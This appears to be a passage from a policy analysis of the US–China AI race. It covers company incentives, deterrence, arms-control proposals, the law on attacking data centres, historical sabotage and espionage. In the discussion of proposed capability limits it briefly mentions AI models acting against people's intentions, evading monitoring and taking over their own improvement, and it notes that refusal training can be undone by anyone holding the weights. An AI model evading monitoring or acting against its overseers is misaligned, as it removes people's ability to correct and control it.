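Even in a trust dilemma, a takeover could start a race if the other government saw it as a decision to build superintelligence first. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it also sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back, and considers that outcome equally bad, it will go ahead. A government that put the chance of its rival building one at only 5 per cent would hold back, but the announcement of a takeover abroad could raise that estimate above 10 per cent within days. If the announcement included a pause in training and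 an invitation to inspectors, it might lower the estimate instead.

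## Deterring and reassuring when companies make the decisions

A rival government that fears the American lead in AI can threaten or bargain with Washington, but in 2026 companies still decided how fast to develop AI. A threat to Washington may have little effect on a company that would suffer only a small part of the harm, and a promise from Washington may fail if companies do not cooperate.

### Who gains from a race and who pays for a war

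*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies leaders whose share of a war's gains differs from their share of its risks. It defines political bias as the first share divided by the second. A general who would receive 10 per cent of the spoils but has 2 per cent of the country's wealth at risk has a bias of 5. A bias of 1 means the leader is unbiased, and the figure can fall below 1, for instance if an elected leader would lose office after a defeat.

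Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that both prefer to war, unless they face the commitment problem. If the leaders are biased enough, no payment will prevent war, even when each knows exactly how strong the other side is.

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader expects to lose 10 and so prefers peace, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 attacks. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, the unbiased leader pays 10 to avoid war, but if both have a bias of 3, they fight.

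In Jackson and Morelli's model, leaders choose whether to go to war. An AI company chooses only how fast to develop AI, which may lead a foreign government to choose war, so applying their idea to companies is an inference. Suppose racing brings a nation 100 but adds a 5 per cent risk of a war in which it would lose 10,000. If the company gets 30 of the gain and bears 1 per cent of the loss, it can expect to gain 25 from racing, while the nation as a whole can expect to lose 400.

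| | Gain from racing | Expected loss from war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nation | 100 | 500 | −400 |
| Company | 30 | 5 | +25 |

The company has a bias of 30 and races, although the nation would be much better off if it did not. The nation should want the company to stop once racing adds more than 1 percentage point to the risk of war, but the company would continue until the added risk reached 30 percentage points. If a rival's threats raised the risk from 5 to 25 per cent, the nation's expected loss would grow by 2,000 and the company's by only 20, and the company would still race.

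The 1 per cent figure covers only the company's money. A war would also endanger its executives and engineers, and some of them might care more about that than about any profit. But an executive who slowed down alone might expect a competitor to take the gain while the risk of war stayed almost the same.

### Ways to correct the company's incentives

A government could make the company liable for more of the harm. In the example, the company would lose its reason to race if it had to pay at least 600, or 6 per cent of the cost of a war. If the company is worth only 300, it cannot pay that much, and a 5 per cent risk of losing everything is an expected loss of only 15. Courts would also have to still function after the war and hold the company responsible for a foreign government's decision to attack.

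The government could instead charge the company in advance. Any charge above 25 would be enough to deter it from racing, and bankruptcy after a war would no longer matter. But officials would have to estimate how much racing adds to the risk of war, and the right policy depends heavily on that estimate. If racing added only half a percentage point, the nation's expected loss would be 50 and it would gain from letting the company race.

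Legal limits on development would work even if the company cared nothing about war. But they depend on officials whose incentives match the nation's. A president might get the credit for an AI boom and leave the danger to a successor. Jackson and Morelli also show that citizens can benefit from a leader more warlike than they are, because frightened opponents concede more to keep the peace. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends their model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. In that version, a country that can choose its leader always picks one biased towards war.

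By the same reasoning, a home government might tolerate a reckless company in the hope that a rival would offer concessions. This is dangerous, because when Jackson and Morelli add uncertainty about the countries' future strength to their model, leaders chosen for their bias sometimes end up at war.

A rival could also threaten the company directly, with sanctions, the loss of a market or damage to its computers. A guaranteed loss of more than 25 would change the company's decision, and would be far smaller than the losses from a war. Musk's reported fear of nuclear retaliation over Crimea suggests that a foreign government can sometimes influence an owner without going through Washington. But a company with no customers in the rival's country has little to lose from sanctions or a market ban, and sabotage could draw in the home government. The company might also ask its government for protection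 and accept more state control in return, which would raise q.

Paying the company to slow down looks cheap. Racing leaves the rest of the nation 425 worse off and the company 25 better off, so both would do better with a payment of 50 than with a race. But if there were several companies, the government would have to pay all of them, including some that only pretended they would race.

### Two countries or several companies

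RAND's prisoner's dilemma model leaves these differences out. Two countries choose at the same time between a cautious approach to AGI and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will succeed. The winner receives A and the other country B. If both choose the same approach, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Both countries also lose c if either accelerates, because haste makes an uncontrolled AI or a great-power conflict more likely.

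A country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If c is larger than that, the countries are in a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, which makes the left side 20. The table shows one player's payoffs. The last column departs from RAND's model by replacing the countries with companies that have a bias of 30, so each company counts a shared loss of 30 as only 1.

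| Outcome for one player | Country, c = 10 | Country, c = 30 | Company, c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It alone accelerates | 70 | 50 | 79 |
| It alone holds back | 30 | 10 | 39 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 | 59 |

When c is 30, two governments could make a stable agreement to hold back, because neither would gain by breaking it. The companies would still accelerate. They would gain almost nothing from even a perfect agreement, since they get 60 if both hold back and 59 if both race.

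RAND assumes that governments set priorities and companies follow them, and it leaves races with more players to later research. The assumption matters most when the governments already want to cooperate. Building trust between Washington and Beijing would not be enough, because each would also have to restrain its own companies. Competition at home makes this harder, because the United States may care little which American company wins, while for each company, being the winner is most of what is at stake.

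RAND also considers a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. The countries can agree to hold back on the understanding that if one accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. The agreement is most likely to last if AGI is probably far off and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. To punish a breach, each country must be able to detect it. If companies act independently, each country would also have to work out whether the other government had ordered the breach or failed to prevent it. If it punished either case in the same way, one company could end an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

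### What Washington could promise

Washington could also promise its rivals that it would not use an AI lead to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, describes several ways to make such a promise believable, including costly signals.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | The penalty may be small compared with the gain from domination |
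| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models obey limits | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | AI chips held in another country | The deposit may be too small, or the United States may take it back by force |

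Sunk costs fail to reassure rivals in this situation because an aggressive government would gladly bear them to look peaceful. It has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained government does, since it expects to dominate its rivals afterwards.

Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. If an aggressive government valued domination at 1,000 and the reputation it would lose by breaking a pledge at 50, the pledge would reassure nobody. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to do so. A sincere promise could also fail if a new president had different goals, or if power changed the goals of the president who made it.

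Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to break the promise. For example, American AI models might be unable to design certain weapons, or might refuse to design them no matter who gave the order. A more speculative version would use weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked.

Nobody can yet make AI models refuse reliably. A foreign government would also have to be confident that no secret model existed, and checking might require it to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Even a model that stayed within its limits could contribute to research with military uses or help to build a successor without those limits. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several imperfect measures.

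They give three replies to the objection that companies, not Washington, are building these systems. The government could buy what it needs, it could become more closely involved with the companies, or adversaries could believe the government and the companies are closely linked even if they are not.

These are good reasons for Washington to make promises, but they do not show that it could keep them without the companies' cooperation. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Developers write those documents, so Washington would need their agreement or a law. The replies also do not address the case of a company that threatens a foreign state on its own initiative.

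Companies' advertising can also weaken Washington's reassurances. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises the leader in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential if its rival feels insecure. He adds that companies have much more influence than the US government over beliefs about that potential, and strong reasons to make bold claims because these attract investors. If Beijing regards the companies as part of the American state, it may treat their claims as statements of national intent.

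### Promises that survive a change of control

A company's promise about AI may last only as long as the same people control the company. The next table covers a state takeover, but a new private owner could also drop the company's policies.

| Promise | Who could undo it | After a state takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A company's policy against some military uses | Its managers | New managers can drop it |
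| A contract that limits what the government may do | The company and the government together | The government controls both sides |
| Limits trained into a model | Anyone with the weights and enough skill | Officials can have the model retrained |
| A president's pledge | That president or a later one | It may last until the next election |
| An act of Congress | Congress | It still applies, if courts enforce it |
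| Chips held in another country | The host country | The host can still seize them |

The promises that companies can make by themselves are the least likely to survive a government takeover, which is when a rival would most need them. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. An American company's refusal to help with an attack may reassure Beijing today, but it is weak evidence of what the same model would do under government control.

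Laws are more durable if they apply to whoever runs a model, including the government. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-run attack that was over in a day. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert operations, sometimes for long periods.

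Holding chips abroad as a guarantee does not depend on Congress or the company's managers. The United States could use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Companies might find this easier to arrange than governments would, since they can build data centres near foreign customers for commercial reasons. But the guarantee would be weak if the government could move its best models to chips at home before attacking. A loss that seems enormous today might also matter little to a country that AI had made much richer.

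### A cartel of states and companies

A company and its government might have to make a promise together if neither can make a reliable one alone. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose such an arrangement in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They expect ordinary arms control to fail because inspectors could not tell military AI from civilian AI without learning other secrets.

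Vaynman and Volpe would therefore try to make the military uses of AI easier to recognize, rather than restrict AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards. Military systems might have to carry a digital mark, use special chips or run on separate networks, and members would audit one another. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same standards to buy its military AI. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States and China could do this alone, because companies may have as much influence as states over how AI spreads.

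They expect companies to join for commercial reasons and give examples from other industries. Certified wood sells for more. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which tries to stop the sale of diamonds that finance wars, governments provide customs checks that companies could not carry out themselves.

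Chemical manufacturers gave up much less than a leading AI developer might. They could follow the convention and stay in business, whereas an AI company might fear losing its lead for good. Vaynman and Volpe's scheme does not limit the speed of civilian development, so it avoids part of this problem but would not stop the race described in RAND's model.

The marks would mainly help by showing a rival how much AI the home government was using for military purposes. If q were low, the rival could see that. But the marks would not show how quickly officials could turn a civilian model to military use in a crisis.

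Vaynman and Volpe argue that for the cartel to succeed, no member should be able to keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from cheating, and the rules must not expose information that companies need to protect. They also assume that AGI would not let the first country to build it eliminate its adversaries. A rival that shared this assumption would already have little reason to attack preventively. The cartel is therefore better suited to steady competition than to a race in which one side expects total defeat.

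### Limits agreed among companies

On November 30, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more direct restraint on the race by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

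OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure progress. Companies would publish their models' pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Each company would promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

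Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's figures, but objects to relying on pretraining loss alone because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback to solve problems and write code.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored GPT-4o's overall ability at 127 and o1's at 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

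Kaplan also warns that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

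Kaplan suggests combining these measures with proposals by Dario Amodei, his chief executive. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation. They include evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement.

Common limits would address a cause of the race that liability does not, because a company could slow down without expecting its competitors to overtake it. They would also reach the people who set the pace of development, which a threat to Washington might not do. But the limits depend on whether companies can control their models, not on whether a foreign government feels safe, so a company that met every safety condition could keep increasing its country's lead.

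The effects would also depend on which companies took part. If only American companies did, Chinese companies could catch up, which might calm Beijing but would give the American companies a reason to leave. If Chinese companies joined too, the American lead might last longer but would grow more slowly, giving both governments more time to negotiate. Published figures could help both governments judge the size of the lead, but not q.

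Without a law, any company could withdraw. A government that took over a company could also end that company's participation, and officials who took over to win a race would have little interest in keeping to the limits.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

By late 2026 the two governments were discussing AI directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

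US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Even if both governments kept the agreement, it would govern how their armed forces used AI and would not affect how fast companies developed it.

The incident channel could be more useful for problems that companies cause. If an American company's AI system broke into Chinese computers by mistake, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. To accept this, Beijing would have to believe that Washington did not control the company, and it might then ask why not. A record of admitting such incidents promptly would make the explanation more convincing.

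Mazarr suggests that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, but sees them as a basis for further steps, such as working together to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Governments could keep this promise without companies' help, because they command the forces that would attack. But the promise would matter most, and be hardest to keep, if a company's progress later convinced one government that it was about to fall permanently behind.

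## Attacking, copying or buying from a private company

A government that fears a rival's AI lead can attack the rival, but if a company holds the lead, the government can also try to buy, copy or steal the technology. Companies usually guard their sites less heavily than armies do, so those sites are easier to attack. But companies also sell and publish much of what they make, which makes an attack less necessary.

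### How extreme an attack is and how easily it can be traced

Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, classifies attacks on AI development by how extreme they are and how clearly the victim can trace them to a state. The mildest interfere quietly with software, and the most extreme are missile strikes on data centres. IAPS ranks assassinating researchers between sabotage and missile strikes, and thinks China would be much less likely to use the more severe methods.

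Extreme attacks are usually easy to trace. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, because US sensors would detect the attack and very few states could carry it out. A quiet attack might never be traced, but Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. He is confident that some attacks are too limited to provoke nuclear retaliation, but neither side can know in advance where the limit is. Sabotage that a government thought was minor could therefore start a war.

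Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is behind in AI, because it might accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's more valuable one.

A company may be an easier target than a state facility. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that companies design data centres as commercial facilities and do not equip them to withstand military attack. The largest are the size of small cities, so they are hard to hide and very expensive to protect.

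The next table uses invented numbers. Successful sabotage is worth 20 to the rival, or 10 if the victim can move its work to other sites. The rival suffers retaliation if the victim traces the sabotage, whether or not the attack succeeds.

| Target | Chance of success | Expected gain | Loss if traced | Sabotage pays if the chance of being traced is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded state laboratory | 0.2 | 4 | 50 | 8% |
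| Company with one main site | 0.4 | 8 | 30 | 27% |
| Company with many sites | 0.4 | 4 | 30 | 13% |

The attacker in this example loses less by attacking the company, partly because the company's government retaliates less for an attack on commercial property. That assumption is uncertain, and if the loss were 50 for every target, the company with many sites would be no more attractive a target than the state laboratory. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively.

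### The law on attacking a company's site

Private ownership of a target makes almost no difference under the United Nations Charter, which governs when states may use force. Just Security's *International Law and Cyber Attacks* explains that a state can violate another country's sovereignty by interfering with computers there, even if a private company owns them. If the operation causes serious injury or physical damage, it can count as an armed attack, and the victim's government may then respond with force. Bombing a company's data centre in Virginia would therefore be an attack on the United States.

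For a less serious violation, the government may take countermeasures, such as hacking the attacker's computers, but the company has no right to do this on its own. A strike motivated by the attacker's fear of future decline would probably be illegal. Mueller notes that preventive war usually is, whereas preemptive war may be legal.

Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict protects civilian property, including a company's, unless the property becomes a military objective. Property is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States accepts this definition but has not joined the treaty that contains it.

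Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test to cloud computing. A data centre is a target only if it is serving the military or is almost certain to do so, and a company's contract with the armed forces is not enough. A data centre that runs military AI would qualify, but not one that trained a model before the armed forces began running it elsewhere.

Under the prevailing view, an attacker unsure whether a site is civilian or military must treat it as civilian. A government that plans for the worst would treat it as military, because Washington might one day take over the company. An attack based only on that possibility would therefore have little support in law.

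A company loses some of this protection as it works more closely with the armed forces. Data centres often run civilian and military work on the same machines, and the United States and Israel hold that military use can make the whole building a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees that the building is a target, but would still require the attacker to weigh the harm to servers that only civilians use.

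Employees could also be at risk. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026) write in *In the Line of Fire* that an adversary might argue that engineers who carry out offensive cyber operations, or refine AI models that identify targets, are taking a direct part in the war and have lost their protection as civilians. This argument would be easier to make about the Anthropic engineers who reportedly worked inside the NSA than about their colleagues in San Francisco. Close cooperation can therefore raise q and also make an attack easier to justify.

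### Rocket scientists, reactor parts and a film studio

In 1962 Egypt tested rockets that German scientists had helped build. Israeli agents responded by sending letter bombs and threatening the scientists and their families. Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company that supplied the programme, disappeared that September, and later accounts say Israeli agents killed him.

The campaign was difficult to hide. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two people for threatening a scientist's daughter on Israel's behalf. The head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Isser Harel, resigned that month after quarrelling with the prime minister over the campaign. West Germany later helped bring the scientists home with better jobs, and most left Egypt within a few years. The threats probably made these offers more appealing, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. But a government that wants to weaken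 a company can often hire its experts instead of attacking them.

Israel also tried to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear reactor that France had agreed to supply. In April 1979, explosions damaged the reactor's cores at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, a few days before they were due to leave for Iraq. The site belonged to a company that made parts for nuclear ships and reactors, according to Shafaq News' *Seeking to thwart Iraq's nuclear program Israel bombed French warehouse, book claims*.

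Environmental groups claimed responsibility, but the police did not take them seriously. *'Foreign agents' blew up N-gear* (The Press, 1979) reported that the local mayor blamed foreign agents. The political scientist Dan Reiter attributes the attack to Israeli intelligence. The explosions also damaged equipment meant for Belgium and West Germany, which had no part in the dispute. An attack on a company that serves many countries can easily harm uninvolved customers like these.

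The sabotage gained Israel some time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* says it set the project back six months, while Time's *Attack* says it delayed delivery by two years. France still supplied the reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in Iraq in June 1981, before it began operating.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor was not a success, though many people regard it as one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and the French technicians who worked there would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put more resources into nuclear weapons and hid the programme from foreign inspectors.

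An attack on an AI company might backfire in a similar way. The home government could respond by taking control of the company's work and moving it to guarded sites, in which case the rival would have gained a few months but caused the takeover it feared.

The 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, a Japanese-owned American film studio, was closer to an attack on an AI company. Sony Pictures had made a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. Hackers destroyed data on the studio's computers and published private emails and other confidential material.

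The FBI blamed North Korea in December 2014, less than a month after the hack became public. President Obama promised a proportional response, and in January 2015 the United States sanctioned three North Korean organizations and ten individuals. Federal prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in 2018.

*International Law and Cyber Attacks*, written soon after the 2014 Sony hack, concludes that the hack was not an armed attack but did violate American sovereignty if North Korea was responsible. *The 2014 Sony Hack* (2017) makes the stronger claim that the operation as a whole was arguably an orchestrated attack on the United States.

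Washington responded mildly to the attack on the film studio, and France did not publicly retaliate for the 1979 sabotage of the reactor parts. These cases suggest that a state can damage a company on another country's territory without starting a war. But neither the studio nor the reactor parts were important to the host country's power. A government would probably respond more forcefully to an attack on a company it considered essential to its future security.

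### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026; Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). UNIDIR calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres.

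The strikes interrupted banking and food-delivery services, and Amazon's sites in the Emirates were still not working normally ten days later. On March 24 Amazon reported another disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Amazon helped customers move to its servers elsewhere, which limited the harm.

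Iran said the sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. Amazon has contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces, but there is no public evidence that either used these data centres. The Pentagon normally requires contractors to store its data in the United States. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), one expert said that the targeted site was very probably civilian and that the attack was therefore unlawful.

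*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research organization RUSI, attributes the strikes to Iran's broader aims of harming America's allies in the Gulf, using up their air defences and imposing economic costs. The strikes were therefore not a preventive attack on American AI, and they came during a war that had already begun. But they showed that a government at war may attack a company's data centres even when it has little evidence that they serve its enemy.

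They also showed that a company can have valuable equipment outside its home country's protection. An attack on equipment in the Emirates is legally an attack on the Emirates, even if the owner is American. A rival could therefore harm an American AI company without touching American soil, which might carry less risk of war with Washington. Some risk would remain, since Hickey and colleagues report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on March 5, apparently in response.

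### Catching up without an attack

A rival that can copy a lead may not need to destroy it. Mueller uses the term "fast follower" for a China that is content to let the Americans reach AGI first. A fast follower would leave the expensive discoveries to American companies and concentrate on espionage.

Rivals can catch up with a private company more easily than with a state weapons laboratory, which keeps its results secret and sells nothing to foreigners. An AI company sells access to its models, and its researchers publish papers and move between employers. Competitors can also train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, but they can't easily stop determined customers from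 using accounts registered elsewhere.

Rivals can also copy a company's technology by spying. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to IAPS, American AI projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress. Spying could also reassure Beijing if it showed that American companies had a smaller lead than they claimed.

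American analysts recommend similar methods to their own government. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a research organization in Washington, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Neither government would have to choose in advance between copying and force.

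Chinese companies can realistically follow American ones, since their best models trail the best public American models by some months. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the gap between models is narrower than benchmarks suggest, and advanced chips are the clearest American advantage. When JPMorganChase wrote in May, DeepSeek's V4, which the company reportedly trained on Huawei chips, was behind the leading American models but better than any American model that the public could download and run.

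A lag of a few months may be shorter than the time Washington needs to put a breakthrough to military use. CNAS similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail.

Copying the leader's models may not be enough for a rival to catch up. IAPS warns that China's shortage of computing power could keep it behind even if it had the same models. A copied model is also little help if the leader's AI is already rapidly designing its own successors. JPMorganChase notes that governments and companies have little incentive to reveal their progress, so outsiders may not know the size of the gap until something like a surprising new model exposes it. Comparisons of public models also leave out unreleased ones.

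Following the leader is less useful to other countries. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia has no other way to compete. Russia could download Chinese models, but it would then depend on China and still need enough computers to run them.

Copying can also make the leader more likely to attack. Burdette and Demelash find that protecting a monopoly on AGI is a relatively strong motive for attacking, so a theft by China could alarm the United States even if it reassured China.

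### When bans and secrecy close the alternatives

Suppose a crisis has raised q to 0.5. If the rival can copy a share k of the American lead in time, its remaining disadvantage is q(1 − k). In the two-period example, peace is then worth 1.7 − 0.7q(1 − k), while an attack is still worth 1.5.

| Share of the lead the rival can copy, k | Disadvantage that remains | Value of peace | Rival's better choice |
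|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.56 | Wait |
| 30% | 0.35 | 1.46 | Attack |
| None | 0.50 | 1.35 | Attack |

The rival waits as long as it can copy more than about 43 per cent of the lead. Export bans, withheld models and tighter security could all push the share below that level. With q at only 0.2, the rival would wait even if it could copy nothing. These measures are therefore most dangerous when the rival already thinks Washington can use much of what American companies build.

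Export bans on chips limit what a rival can do with the ideas and models it obtains. JPMorganChase says the Biden administration focused on denying technology to China, partly because it assumed that China building AGI first would have irreversible consequences. The Trump administration has given more weight to American companies' sales abroad. AI companies encouraged this change by arguing that export restrictions cost them revenue they need to stay ahead. Their commercial interests therefore help to preserve one alternative to the use of force, though the companies are not acting to prevent war.

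A rival facing a ban can also use economic pressure. China controls much of the world's supply of critical minerals, and JPMorganChase says dependence on these minerals has made the United States reluctant to retaliate against China. If China could trade minerals for chips, it would have less reason to consider an attack.

Withholding a model has a different effect because it shuts out even paying customers. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China call Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the general public, a "reverse DeepSeek". DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Americans in January 2025 by showing that China was closer than they thought. Mythos may have shown Chinese observers that they were further behind than they thought. Even if a company withholds a model purely for safety, a rival could conclude that it can no longer get close to the lead by buying access.

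Government orders, such as the one that withdrew Anthropic's models in June, make access less reliable too. Trade can discourage an attack only if the buyer expects the trade to continue. Mueller argues that rewards work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Selling access to a model over the internet fits this description, because the company can cut off a customer whose government attacks it. But if the US government might cut off access even without an attack, the rival government has less to lose by attacking.

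Security is the hardest case. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. Better security would protect models from criminals and terrorists as well as from Beijing, but it could also take away the follower's best chance of catching up. Katzke and Futerman warned that a state project could do the same.

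IAPS says that people who favour deterrence by mutual sabotage might prefer companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of what the companies were doing, and could interfere with computers instead of bombing buildings. This is risky because anyone else could exploit the same weaknesses, and a thief who stole a model might remove its safeguards or let it spread.

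Governments could avoid part of this dilemma by protecting AI companies against destruction as well as theft. Spare data centres and backup copies in several places make an attack less useful without preventing a rival from buying or developing similar technology. Frelinger and Mueller favour this kind of resilience and do not propose restricting the pace of AI progress. In the example, if such measures reduced the value of an attack from 1.5 to 1.4, a rival that could copy only 30 per cent of the lead would wait, but one that could copy nothing would still attack.
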